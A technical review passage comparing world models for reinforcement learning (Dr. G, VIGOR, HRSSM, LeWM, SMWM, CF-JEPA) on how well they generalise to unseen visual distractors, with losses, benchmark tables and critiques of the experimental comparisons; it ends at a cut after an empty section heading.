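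In video world models, depth can supplement image prediction rather than replace it. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) adds a depth branch to a model that generates videos of robot arms, because a model can produce convincing pixels but get the depth order of surfaces or the points of contact wrong. The depth branch takes features from the image network but sends none back, so users can switch it off after training. During training, its loss still shapes the layers both branches share.

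*SeGo-WAM* (2026) distinguishes two ways appearance can influence a robot's actions. The policy can have access to colour images, or training can require the model to predict them. ReCoRe predicts depth instead of colour during training, but its actor still depends on an encoder that receives colour images. If that encoder produces unfamiliar embeddings for an unfamiliar wallpaper, the error can reach the actor. SeGo-WAM instead keeps colour prediction in training, because it improves the policy, but chooses actions only from depth and the features of a pretrained vision network. Appearance can still affect those actions, because the features are computed from the colour image, as is the depth map if the robot has no depth sensor.

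## Dr. G and VIGOR: clean training, unseen test conditions

ReCoRe's agents trained in many rooms with many textures. An agent that trains in one clean scene gets no such variety, so the designer has to create it by altering the images. Dr. G and VIGOR both blend unrelated photographs into training images and train the world model to reach the same latent states with and without them. Neither needs the depth maps that ReCoRe relies on. They differ mainly in how they make the latent states agree, with Dr. G using contrastive losses and VIGOR regressing one embedding directly onto another.

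### Dr. G's losses

*Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2025) builds on the first version of Dreamer. It keeps Dreamer's RSSM, reward prediction, actor and critic but removes the decoder. The preprint appeared in June 2025 but has a 2023 conference copyright, which probably explains why it does not use DreamerV3.

Dr. G makes two altered versions of each training image. The soft version shifts the image by a few pixels. The hard version blends the image $o$ with a random photograph $p$, giving $(1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,p$. Dr. G also replaces the decoder with three losses.

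1. The encoder embeds the hard version as $z_t^h$, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder embeds the soft version as $z_t^s$. An InfoNCE loss, with the same kind of learned score as ReCoRe's, requires $z_t^s$ to score higher with the hard version of its own image than with the hard versions of the other images in the batch.

2. The RSSM computes a latent state $x_t^h$ from its previous state, the last action and the embedding $z_t^h$. Another contrastive loss of the same form matches $x_t^h$ with $z_t^h$. Ha and colleagues describe this as contrasting dreams with reality.

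3. An inverse-dynamics network predicts the action from $x_t^h$ and $x_{t+1}^h$. CF-JEPA also uses inverse dynamics, in a joint-embedding model.

The photograph appears only in the hard version, so it does not help the encoder find the match. The real background does not help either, because in clean training it looks much the same in every image. The images differ mostly in the robot's pose, so the encoder has to find that pose behind the photograph.

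The name "dream" is a little misleading because, according to the paper's formula, $x_t^h$ already contains information from the embedding it has to match. CoRe instead makes its forecast before the image arrives. In Dr. G, only the KL term directly trains the forecast made without the new image.

### Dr. G's own tests

Ha and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps in the default scenes of six DeepMind Control tasks, with three runs per task. They then tested the agents with natural videos in the background. The easy test uses fairly calm videos. The hard test uses videos that change more and also removes the simulator's sky backdrop. The table gives average returns over the six tasks, calculated from the published scores.

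| Agent | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. G | 560 | 509 |
| SODA | 493 | 244 |
| CURL | 282 | 59 |
| DreamerPro | 68 | 63 |
| Dreamer | 60 | 52 |

SODA is a model-free agent that trains the embeddings of altered and unaltered images to be similar. It is the most informative comparison because it also trains with blended photographs. The very low scores of Dreamer and DreamerPro mainly show that these world models perform poorly on background videos unlike anything in their training.

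Ha and colleagues report an improvement of 117 per cent over earlier methods, which is the average percentage gain in the 10 of 12 comparisons that Dr. G won. It leaves out the two that Dr. G lost, Ball in Cup and Cartpole with easy videos, where it scored 701 and 572 and the best competitors scored 903 and 758. Dr. G's average score in the table is 14 per cent higher than SODA's with easy videos and 109 per cent higher with hard ones.

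Removing the loss that contrasts dreams with reality made performance very poor, whether or not the other contrastive loss remained. This is to be expected, because without a decoder the dream-reality loss is the main visual training signal for the latent state. Removing inverse dynamics also lowered scores considerably.

In the Robosuite simulator, the agents trained with clean backgrounds and objects and were then tested in scenes with three levels of visual change. On the door-opening task, Dr. G scored 465 at the easy level, compared with 408 for SODA and 389 for DreamerPro. At the hard level, they scored 381, 368 and 341. DreamerPro had nearly failed with background videos but stayed fairly close to Dr. G here. No agent scored above 3.3 on fitting nuts onto pegs, so the scores on that task don't measure generalisation.

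### How an encoder error can grow

VIGOR, which Park and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses a problem that they consider specific to world models. Suppose an unfamiliar wall colour shifts the encoder's output from $z_t$ to $z_t + \delta$. A model-free agent uses the faulty embedding once, to choose an action. A planner passes it to the dynamics network $d$, passes the result to $d$ again, and so on. If $d$ can stretch the distance between two latent states by at most a factor $L$ per step, the error after $k$ steps is at most

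$$L^k \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

With $L = 1.5$, an error of 0.1 can grow to 0.34 in three steps. With $L$ below 1, the error would shrink. Clean training doesn't control how $d$ behaves far from the latent states in the training data, so a new scene may produce large errors even if the model forecasts well in the old one.

Park and colleagues built VIGOR mainly on TD-MPC2, a world model without a decoder. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, argue that predicting future images accurately over long periods is difficult and does not necessarily improve control. Their model predicts embeddings, rewards and values, where a value is the total future reward that the agent can expect. With encoder $h$, the part of the loss that trains the dynamics is

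$$\big\lVert d(z_t, a_t) - \text{sg}\big(h(x_{t+1})\big) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation and "sg" again marks a stop-gradient. The agent plans at every step. In VIGOR's experiments, it compares 512 action sequences, each three steps long, by adding the predicted rewards to the estimated value at the end. It refines the candidates six times, much as PlaNet does, and carries out the first action of the result.

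DreamerV3 does not plan when choosing an action, so a faulty embedding does not pass through an imagined trajectory then. It can still affect later decisions through the RSSM's memory.

### VIGOR's three parts

VIGOR keeps TD-MPC2's planner and changes how the world model learns.

**Splitting the batch.** VIGOR randomly shifts every training image, with four pixels of padding. In a random half of the batch, it then blends each shifted image in equal parts with a photograph from the Places dataset. Let $x^w$ denote the images that are only shifted and $x^{ws}$ those that are also blended. The encoder maps the mixed batch to embeddings $z_t^m$.

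**Dynamics consistency.** The model starts from $z_t^m$ and rolls forward with the recorded actions, $\hat z_{t+k}^m = d(\hat z_{t+k-1}^m, a_{t+k-1})$. At each step, it has to match the embedding $z_{t+k}^w$ of the later image with a shift but no photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \lambda^{k-1} \big\lVert \hat z_{t+k}^m - \text{sg}(z_{t+k}^w) \big\rVert^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, each step counts half as much as the one before. The target contains no forest, even when the forecast starts from an image with a forest blended into it.

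**Encoder alignment.** Training the dynamics on both kinds of image can make the encoder's output drift. VIGOR therefore also compares the two versions of the same image directly, after scaling both embeddings to length 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ES}} = \left\lVert \frac{z_t^{ws}}{\lVert z_t^{ws}\rVert} - \text{sg}\!\left(\frac{z_t^{w}}{\lVert z_t^{w}\rVert}\right) \right\rVert^2.$$

This loss is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. Park and colleagues adapted it from SODA.

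Neither loss contains negative pairs, so neither prevents collapse. But the reward and value losses also train TD-MPC2's encoder, and a constant embedding would predict rewards and values badly. If rewards were absent or very rare, VIGOR would have less protection against collapse than a contrastive method.

### The comparison under seven distractors

Park and colleagues trained VIGOR and eight other methods in clean scenes and tested them under Yuan and colleagues' RL-ViGen protocol. In DeepMind Control, the test covers six tasks and the seven distractors described earlier, at two levels of difficulty. In Robosuite, it covers four tasks in scenes that combine several visual changes, at three levels. The table gives mean returns over ten random seeds.

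| Method | World model | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR on TD-MPC2 | yes | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| VIGOR on DreamerV3 | yes | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| SRM | no | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| SVEA | no | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| SimGRL | no | 710.2 | 40.3 |
| HRSSM | yes | 663.1 | 45.1 |
| DreamerV3 | yes | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DrQ-v2 | no | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| Dr. G | yes | 623.7 | 54.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 599.1 | 40.2 |

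SRM splits an image into spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, and replaces a random part of them with noise. SVEA estimates values from strongly altered images but takes its training targets from images without the strong alteration. SimGRL blends photographs into all its training images. In DeepMind Control, these three model-free agents beat every world model except VIGOR, so learning a world model did not by itself give an advantage in new scenes.

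VIGOR's lead over SRM in DeepMind Control is only 3.4 per cent. It had the highest mean on all six tasks in the main comparison, but its lead on Cartpole was only 746.0 to 745.7. Although VIGOR had trained with blended photographs, it was not the best method for background videos, and SimGRL did best with the hard ones.

VIGOR and TD-MPC2 were the only world models that learned much faster than the model-free agents in Robosuite. VIGOR needed an average of 740 episodes to reach three quarters of TD-MPC2's final training return, while the fastest model-free agent needed 1,365. DreamerV3 and Dr. G needed more than 1,800, and HRSSM did not reach that level within the 2,000-episode limit. The alterations take extra computing time, so VIGOR trails TD-MPC2 somewhat when both train for the same number of hours.

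### Dr. G against DreamerV3

Dr. G scored slightly lower than DreamerV3 in both simulators, even though only Dr. G was designed for new visual conditions. In DeepMind Control, the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two means just overlap, so the two methods seem to have done about equally well there.

Which method did better depended on the task. Dr. G outscored DreamerV3 on Finger Spin, 584 to 268, but trailed it on Reacher, 501 to 759. Without Reacher, Dr. G would have had the higher average, 648 to 611. Dr. G's inverse-dynamics loss gives no direct signal about Reacher's fixed target, which a decoder has to draw in every image.

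Dr. G also starts from an older and smaller model. The deterministic memory of its RSSM has 200 numbers, compared with 8,192 for the version of DreamerV3 in this test. The result therefore shows that improving the underlying world model can matter as much as adding a loss designed for robustness, not that Dr. G's losses are useless.

Dr. G also beat Dreamer clearly on a different test, which contained only background videos. These are especially hard for a model that has learned to reconstruct one fixed scene. The newer average covers seven distractors, and changes in the light or in the robot's colour make up much of it.

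The two papers report broadly compatible scores for Dr. G on the control tasks they share, but very different scores on Robosuite's door-opening task. Ha and colleagues reported 465 at the easy level and 381 at the hard level, while Park and colleagues measured an average of 13.2 across three levels. Differences in set-up may explain the gap, but Park and colleagues say they chose only baselines whose reproduced scores were broadly consistent with the original publications. Dr. G's Robosuite result should therefore carry little weight.

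### Why TD-MPC2 scored lowest

TD-MPC2 had no decoder to make it record irrelevant detail, and it learned faster than any other method in clean scenes. It still came last in both simulators. With hard background videos, its normalised score fell to about 0.05.

Removing the decoder means the encoder no longer has to store the background for reconstruction, but it does not train the encoder to handle background changes. As in the counterexample of Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, if a detail never varies in training, none of TD-MPC2's losses can penalise the encoder for reacting to it.

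Park and colleagues attribute TD-MPC2's result to errors that grow during planning. But in their own table, DrQ-v2, which has no dynamics model and so cannot accumulate such errors, scored 626.1 and 41.0, hardly better than TD-MPC2. The encoder alone, having never seen altered backgrounds, may explain most of the failure.

### HRSSM and rankings that change with the test

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) introduces HRSSM, a version of DreamerV3 that replaces the decoder with two other signals. HRSSM scored higher than DreamerV3 in DeepMind Control and lower in Robosuite.

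HRSSM hides random blocks of a video sequence, each covering a patch of the image over several frames, and learns to match the latent states from the masked sequence to those from the complete one. This encourages the model to do without redundant detail, but a random mask can also hide something important. HRSSM therefore adds a bisimulation loss, similar to DBC's, that compares latent states from the masked and complete sequences. Sun and colleagues argue that bisimulation is not enough by itself either, because it relies on a learned dynamics model that irrelevant changes can distort.

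In their own tests, they trained agents with distractors already present. The control tasks used grey video backgrounds, which Luo and colleagues later found little harder than clean scenes. HRSSM did well on most tasks but fell slightly behind RePo on Cartpole, perhaps because the masks often hid the thin pole.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide an outside comparison of HRSSM and DreamerV3 in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. On the Distracting Control Suite, agents trained with distractors and were then tested with unseen background videos. HRSSM averaged 599 and DreamerV3 averaged 277. DreamerV3 scored higher on two robot-arm tasks in front of realistic indoor scenes, with 607 on lifting a cube and 851 on turning a tap. For HRSSM, the paper lists the original scores of 284 and 278.

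Sun and colleagues, using an unofficial implementation, reported only 138 for DreamerV3 on the tap task. Freed and colleagues later reported 851, about six times as much, for a DreamerV3 with 10.5 million parameters, but only 105 for one with 0.7 million. A baseline's size and implementation can evidently change a ranking more than the method under study.

The indoor scenes also show that a model can store the background and still act well. Freed and colleagues took latent states from the cube task and found the most similar states in other episodes. In DreamerV3, 41 per cent of these neighbours had the same background as the original state, compared with 8 per cent in their own model, VIBES, and about 1 per cent expected by chance. The two models' returns did not differ significantly, though VIBES had less than a third as many parameters. A background that stays still throughout an episode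 takes up room in the latent state, but a large enough model apparently has room to spare.

### What the Robosuite scores mean

In Robosuite, VIGOR's mean score was 43.6 per cent higher than SRM's. The lead was smaller on the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores and so limits the influence of a few very good runs. VIGOR scored 58.7 on this measure and SRM scored 50.5, with overlapping confidence intervals.

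In episodes of up to 500 steps, VIGOR scored 332.6 on inserting a peg into a hole, 143.9 on opening a door, 35.4 on lifting a cube and 15.5 on fitting a nut. These were the highest scores in the main comparison, but the agent still mostly failed at the last two tasks.

### VIGOR with a decoder

To find out whether the method depends on TD-MPC2, Park and colleagues also built it into DreamerV3. The RSSM processes a mixed sequence, half of which contains photographs, and a sequence with shifts only. Let $q^w$ be the posterior from the sequence with shifts only, $q^m$ the posterior from the mixed sequence and $p^m$ the mixed sequence's prior. DreamerV3's two KL terms then become

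$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{sg}(q^w)\,\|\,p^m\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(q^m\,\|\,\text{sg}(q^w)\big).$$

The left term trains the forecast made from altered images to match what the model infers from images without photographs. The right term does the same for the latent state computed after each new image arrives. The weights of 1 and 0.1 and the free bits are unchanged.

This version keeps the decoder, which must reconstruct the image without the photograph. For half of the batch, reconstruction therefore becomes denoising, and storing the photograph in the latent state does not help.

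The change raised DreamerV3's average in DeepMind Control from 635.3 to 767.8. The DreamerV3 version scored higher than the TD-MPC2 version of VIGOR on five of the six tasks, averaging 830 to 771 on those five. Its overall average was lower because of Finger Spin, where it scored 458 and results varied enormously between runs. In this comparison, the decoder did not hinder generalisation once the model had learned to treat altered and unaltered images alike.

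The results in Robosuite were more mixed. Door opening improved from 35.0 to 175.2, peg insertion hardly changed, and lifting fell from 23.7 to 12.6. The added losses also lowered door opening and Cheetah Run returns in the training scene.

### What each part contributes

The table gives the main ablations for VIGOR on TD-MPC2. The control tasks are Cartpole and Reacher, and the Robosuite tasks are door opening and peg insertion. Percentages compare each version with the complete method.

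| Version | Two control tasks | Two Robosuite tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete VIGOR | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Shifts only, no photographs | 690.2 (83%) | 113.4 (47%) |
| Photographs in every image, no shifts | 399.4 (48%) | 148.6 (62%) |
| Photographs and shifts in every image | 516.0 (62%) | 188.6 (79%) |
| No dynamics consistency | 734.3 (89%) | 111.1 (46%) |
| No encoder alignment | 770.2 (93%) | 211.0 (88%) |
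| Neither of the two losses | 626.5 (76%) | 79.2 (33%) |

Blending a photograph into every image made agents worse overall on the control tasks. The standard deviation was larger than the mean, and the learning curves show that many of these agents never learned the task properly. A stronger alteration therefore does not always produce a more robust agent. In Robosuite, where the test scenes differ more from training, blending photographs into every image worked better than using none.

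This may also help explain Dr. G's result, because its recurrent model receives only images with photographs during training, much like the versions that did badly here. Park and colleagues did not test Dr. G with a split batch, so this is a guess.

Dynamics consistency mattered most in Robosuite. Without it, VIGOR did no better there than the version trained without photographs. This fits the idea that errors grow when the model uses its own forecasts as input. But the consistency loss also trains the encoder, since its gradient flows back through $z_t^m$, so the ablation does not show whether the benefit comes from better forecasts or better embeddings.

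Park and colleagues also projected forecasts from clean and distracted scenes onto a plane. VIGOR's forecasts stayed close together, while those of TD-MPC2 and Dr. G scattered. Such projections can distort distances, so measuring the error in the latent space after one, two and three steps would test the explanation more directly. Park and colleagues found that VIGOR still learned reliably when they varied the planning horizon from 3 to 10 steps, but they report only learning curves for this experiment, not returns in new scenes.

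The bottom row of the table probably describes ordinary TD-MPC2, because its scores exactly match TD-MPC2's averages on the same tasks in the main comparison. The table therefore seems to contain no version with the photographs but without either of the new losses, so we can't tell how much the photographs alone would help.

### Contrast or direct regression

Park and colleagues conclude that direct regression suits world models better than contrastive learning. They base this partly on VIGOR outperforming Dr. G and partly on VIGOR doing worse under most distractors on Finger Spin, Cheetah Run and Walker Walk when they replaced its encoder alignment with a contrastive loss.

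The replacement changed the image pairs as well as the form of the loss. Direct alignment compares an image that contains a photograph with one that does not, while the contrastive version, according to its formula, compares two images that have only been randomly shifted. The contrastive loss therefore does not train the encoder to ignore photographs, so its weaker results are to be expected. A fair test would apply both losses to the same image pairs. Dr. G contrasts images with and without photographs, but it also differs from VIGOR in its dynamics model, planner and use of inverse dynamics, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the loss.

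Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat InfoNCE as close to direct alignment with an added term that spreads the embeddings out, so their theory gives no reason to expect a large difference. Negative pairs provide that spread in Dr. G, while reward and value prediction help provide it in VIGOR. It is not yet known whether either works better in a world model.

### The choice of alteration still matters

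Park and colleagues say VIGOR is robust whichever alteration is used. They replaced the photographs with random convolutions, which change colours and textures, or with SRM's frequency masks. All three versions had good average scores on three control tasks.

When distractors were tested individually, VIGOR with random convolutions handled new colours well, but its performance dropped sharply with video backgrounds. This agrees with von Kügelgen and colleagues' finding that an augmentation mainly removes the factors it alters. VIGOR can use several kinds of augmentation, but the designer's choice still affects which new conditions the agent can handle.

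Camera rotation shows the limit most clearly. RL-ViGen's camera test moves the camera slightly but keeps its orientation. Park and colleagues also tested rotating it by up to 27 degrees in an easy version and 72 degrees in a hard one, either at the start of an episode or continuously. Every method's performance dropped sharply, and none controlled the robots reliably. Rotating the camera changes the apparent length and position of the robot's limbs, which blending in a photograph does not. In some episodes the robot left the picture, which no encoder could correct.

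VIGOR's developers produced this ranking by running all the competing methods themselves. They used official or established code and ten seeds, which is more careful than many comparisons, but the disagreements over Dr. G and DreamerV3 show how much such scores depend on the set-up. The ranking also may not hold on other tasks. When Yuan and colleagues compared model-free agents, SRM did best at driving in changed weather, while an agent with an encoder pretrained on photographs did best at indoor navigation. VIGOR has not been tested on either task, and all of its results come from simulation.

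## CF-JEPA: separating what actions change from what they do not

VIGOR and Dr. G learn to ignore whatever their designers blend into the training images. An agent's own actions offer another way to judge relevance, because they change only some parts of a scene. CF-JEPA, a world model published in October 2026, divides its latent state into what actions change and what they do not. It belongs to the joint-embedding (JEPA) family, which predicts embeddings instead of pixels, and it addresses a weakness that researchers found in that family four years earlier.

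### A moving dot in front of noise

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained world models on a million short videos of a dot moving around a square. Each video had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels. The action at each step was the dot's displacement, so a model could in principle predict every position exactly. After training, the model encoded only the first frame of a new video and used the actions to predict the later latent states. The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could recover the dot's position from the latent state at every step.

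The researchers placed either random pixels or small photographs behind the dot. The background changed with every frame in one condition, and in the other it stayed fixed throughout a video but differed between videos. They tested two JEPA models, one trained with InfoNCE and one with VICReg. To prevent collapse, VICReg adds two penalties to the squared prediction error, one for embedding entries that vary too little across the batch and one for entries that are correlated with each other.

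Every method located the dot when there was no background or when the background changed with every frame. Both JEPA models failed when the background was fixed. Reconstruction worked with fixed backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot, and inverse dynamics did well throughout. Sobal and colleagues tried 100 random settings for each type and level of noise, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the JEPA failures. The task may have been easy for reconstruction because its latent state had 512 numbers for an image of only 784 pixels, and could store both the dot and much of the background.

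### Why the fixed background wins

Sobal and colleagues show that an encoder can reduce the whole VICReg loss to zero without recording the dot at all.

1. The encoder copies the values of some background pixels into the embedding.
2. The background is the same in the next frame, so the predictor can ignore the action and return its input unchanged. The prediction error is zero.
3. Each video has its own background, so every entry of the embedding varies across the batch. The variance penalty is zero.
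4. Random pixels are independent of one another, so the correlation penalty is zero as well.

InfoNCE has the same weakness when its negatives come from other videos, as in Gulati and Nemenman's experiments with fixed noise. A dot is a less convenient feature than the noise because the predictor has to learn how actions move it, and because its position provides only two numbers to fill a large embedding, while the noise provides hundreds.

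A fixed object can have the same effect as fixed noise. In another experiment, each video showed three dots in separate colour channels. The actions controlled the first dot, the second moved at random, and the third stayed still, in a position that differed between videos. The table gives the probe's root-mean-square error for each dot's position, on a square with sides of length 1.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
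|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

VICReg located the controlled dot less accurately than an untrained network did (0.235). Inverse dynamics located the controlled dot but did little better than guessing on the stationary one. It gives the better latent state if the stationary dot is irrelevant, like a smudge on the lens. But if that dot marks the place the agent has to reach, the agent needs both positions, and of the methods trained without true positions, only reconstruction recorded both well.

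Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, give a more general account. They prove that an ideal JEPA encoder, limited in how much it can store, keeps the set of features $S$ whose current values reveal most about the same set's next values,

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

where $Y_t(S)$ denotes the values at time $t$. A fixed background determines its own next value completely. A feature that changes slowly comes close, which fits a recent experiment that they review, in which a JEPA trained on the game Pong encoded the score and suppressed the ball.

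### LeWM

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced LeWM, the model on which CF-JEPA builds. LeWM learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. Its encoder compresses each image to 192 numbers, and a predictor computes the next embedding from recent embeddings and the action. The loss has two terms,

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

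where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted embedding and $Z$ contains all embeddings in the batch. SIGReg prevents collapse by projecting the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve. If they form a bell curve along every possible direction, the embeddings as a whole have a Gaussian distribution. A constant embedding would produce a spike instead, which SIGReg penalises.

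To act, the agent encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the goal's, using the same kind of search as PlaNet. On Push-T, where the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given pose, LeWM's success rate was 18 per cent higher than that of PLDM, an earlier JEPA with seven loss terms. LeWM also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a large pretrained vision network.

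SIGReg requires the embeddings to spread out but does not specify what they should record. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) uses the term static collapse for the result, in which background features tend to dominate the embedding if they alone can produce the required distribution. LeWM's original test environments have plain backgrounds. When *MotionJEPA* (2026) replaced these with a wood texture, LeWM's planning success fell substantially, most of all on Push-T and Reacher. The drop was smaller for a variant with inverse dynamics. In *Flow-JEPA* (2026), adding noise to irrelevant parts of the background lowered LeWM's average success from 86 to 67 per cent.

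### The Sensorimotor World Model

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, replaced SIGReg with inverse dynamics. Their model, SMWM, minimises

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \hat a_t - a_t \rVert^2,$$

where a small network predicts the action $\hat a_t$ from $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$. This inverse-dynamics term is the model's only protection against collapse.

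Ivashkov and colleagues used dots on a white canvas to test what information SMWM keeps. When the actions controlled one dot and another moved at random, nearly all the variation in the embeddings lay along two directions, the number needed to represent the controlled dot's position. With two independently controlled dots, it lay along four. In another test, a triangle moved and turned at random. When the actions included only its movements, a decoder trained afterwards drew a round blur in the right place. When they also included its rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way.

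Both losses push the model to drop the random dot, since it carries no information about the action and is impossible to predict. A background that stays still or drifts smoothly is harder to remove. It also carries no information about the action, but it is easy to predict, so storing it barely raises the prediction loss, and SMWM has no term that removes it.

In planning tests, SMWM roughly matched a version trained with SIGReg on three two-dimensional tasks. On OGBench-Cube, where a robot gripper moves a cube, SMWM succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and the SIGReg version in 59 per cent. Part of this gap may be due to the number of past frames given to the predictor. Ivashkov and colleagues used only one on every task, while the original LeWM uses three on OGBench-Cube.

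The weight $\lambda$ also has to be tuned for each task. Ivashkov and colleagues chose it by planning success, using 0.1 for one task and 30 for another, and the best weight for one task made SMWM collapse on Reacher. Their probes also suggest that SMWM is weaker at representing objects that the agent moves only by touching them. A linear probe explained 66 per cent of the variation in the Push-T block's orientation with SMWM and 93 per cent with SIGReg.

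### How CF-JEPA divides the latent state

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, assume that the world consists of a controllable part $s^c$ and an uncontrollable part $s^u$, which evolve separately:

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = T_c(s^{c\prime} \mid s^c, a)\; T_u(s^{u\prime} \mid s^u).$$

The camera image shows both the controllable part of the scene and the background. This setting is a block MDP in which the background follows its own dynamics. CF-JEPA splits the latent state the same way, into 128 numbers $z^c$ for the controllable part and 64 numbers $z^u$ for everything else, and is trained with four losses.

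- **Forward prediction.** One network predicts the next $z^c$ from the current $z^c$ and the action. A smaller network predicts the next $z^u$ from $z^u$ alone.
- **Inverse dynamics.** A small network predicts the action from two consecutive values of $z^c$, which trains the encoder to put information about the action there.
- **Adversarial inverse dynamics.** Another network tries to predict the action from two consecutive values of $z^u$. Its gradient changes sign on the way to the encoder, so the network learns to find traces of the action while the encoder learns to remove them.
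- **SIGReg.** As in LeWM, this keeps the whole latent state spread out.

The planner compares only $z^c$ with the goal, adding up the distance over all predicted steps. Denoised MDP and Iso-Dream also separate what the agent controls from what it does not, but CF-JEPA has no decoder, so it never has to reproduce the background.

The adversarial loss removes the action from $z^u$, but no matching loss removes distractors from $z^c$. The encoder can store a predictable distractor in $z^c$ with little penalty, and SIGReg even requires it to fill 128 dimensions when a simple robot arm has only a few joints. So CF-JEPA provides $z^u$ for distractors but doesn't ensure that the encoder stores them there.

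### Clean scenes and moving rectangles

Byrd and colleagues compared the three models on Reacher, Push-T, Cube and TwoRoom, in which an agent must pass through a doorway. They added two coloured rectangles as distractors, which slide along the edges of the image at random speeds and never cover the task area. The table gives success rates in per cent, first without and then with the rectangles.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
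|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86 / 7 | 66 / 10 | 61 / 48 |
| Push-T | 96 / 1 | 83 / 86 | 78 / 87 |
| Cube | 74 / 42 | 84 / 84 | 81 / 85 |
| TwoRoom | 87 / 33 | 99 / 98 | 95 / 95 |

In clean scenes, CF-JEPA did worst on Reacher and Push-T and came second on the other two tasks. When rectangles were added to the scenes, LeWM lost most of its performance on three tasks. SMWM and CF-JEPA performed almost equally except on Reacher, where SMWM's performance collapsed and CF-JEPA still succeeded 48 per cent of the time.

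The models in the distractor condition had trained with the same kind of rectangles, so the results do not show how a model trained in clean scenes would perform when rectangles appear. Byrd and colleagues report one test in the other direction, in which a CF-JEPA trained on Push-T with rectangles still succeeded in 87 per cent of trials without them.

That is better than the 78 per cent for the model trained in clean scenes. Byrd and colleagues suspect that SIGReg forces the encoder to fill $z^u$, and that because clean Push-T has no irrelevant content, some information about the task ends up there. Probes support this, as the block's position and angle were easier to read from $z^c$ after training with rectangles. The block could easily end up in $z^u$ because it does not move until the agent touches it, so it often provides no information about the action.

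More rectangles widened the gap between the models. With 64 of them on Push-T, SMWM's success rate fell to 27 per cent and CF-JEPA's to 57. With 32 on TwoRoom, SMWM's rate was 46 per cent and CF-JEPA's was 82. SMWM's results varied greatly between training runs, some of which collapsed completely.

On Cube, SMWM did as well as CF-JEPA even with 128 rectangles. To explain this, Byrd and colleagues covered the scene completely or pointed the camera away from the robot, and success did not change. An action in this task specifies where the gripper should go, and separate software works out the joint movements, so the planner needs little more than the goal image. Good scores on Cube are therefore weak evidence that a model perceives the robot. SMWM's clearest advantage over SIGReg came on the same task, so the same caution may apply to it.

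Byrd and colleagues then built a test in which the agent has to see its own arm. A simulated robot controls its joints to move a cube it is already holding to a goal, with 16 rectangles in the image. With a success threshold of 6 centimetres from the goal, CF-JEPA succeeded in 83 per cent of trials, SMWM in 79 and LeWM in 55. With a threshold of 2 centimetres, the rates were 35, 22 and 21 per cent. CF-JEPA's lead at the stricter threshold is tentative, because it is about as large as the standard deviation between its three runs (12 points).

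### Does the split explain the gain?

To measure collapse on Reacher, Byrd and colleagues calculated the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions along which the embeddings vary. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the ratio is 10. With two rectangles, the ratio fell from 48.2 to 2.2 for LeWM, from 3.7 to 1.0 for SMWM and from 42.3 to 12.9 for CF-JEPA. LeWM failed differently in the moving-dot experiment, where the zero-loss solution's embeddings vary widely but encode the wrong thing. Byrd and colleagues do not explain why SIGReg failed to prevent LeWM's collapse on Reacher.

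CF-JEPA combines SIGReg with inverse dynamics, whereas LeWM has only SIGReg and SMWM only inverse dynamics. The combination might prevent collapse even without a divided latent state. The comparison does not include a model with both losses and an undivided latent state, which would show whether it does. The comparison also used SMWM with the loss weights that Ivashkov and colleagues had chosen for clean scenes. A low weight can make SMWM collapse on Reacher, so a higher one might have helped it there.

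Byrd and colleagues showed the split most clearly by training decoders on the frozen latent states for Reacher. The arm was clearly visible in images decoded from $z^c$, blurred in those from $z^u$, and missing entirely from those for SMWM and LeWM. The test images contained no rectangles, so the results show that $z^c$ retains the arm but not that it excludes distractors.

### Actions as interventions

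In causal terms, an intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. A robot that sends random commands to its motors intervenes in this sense. Anything that reliably changes with the commands does so because of them, and finding it requires no list of augmentations.

Recorded actions are often not random. If a driver always brakes at red lights, a network can infer the braking from the light, and inverse dynamics will treat the light as something the driver controls. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In CF-JEPA, the losses would move such a feature from $z^u$ to $z^c$. Byrd and colleagues' recordings came from experts, scripts and trained agents, but the rectangles moved independently of the actions, so the tests did not include this case.

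Controllable things can be irrelevant, like the coloured grids of Hutson and colleagues. The robot's shadow or its reflection in a window would also belong to the controllable part.

### What matters but does not respond

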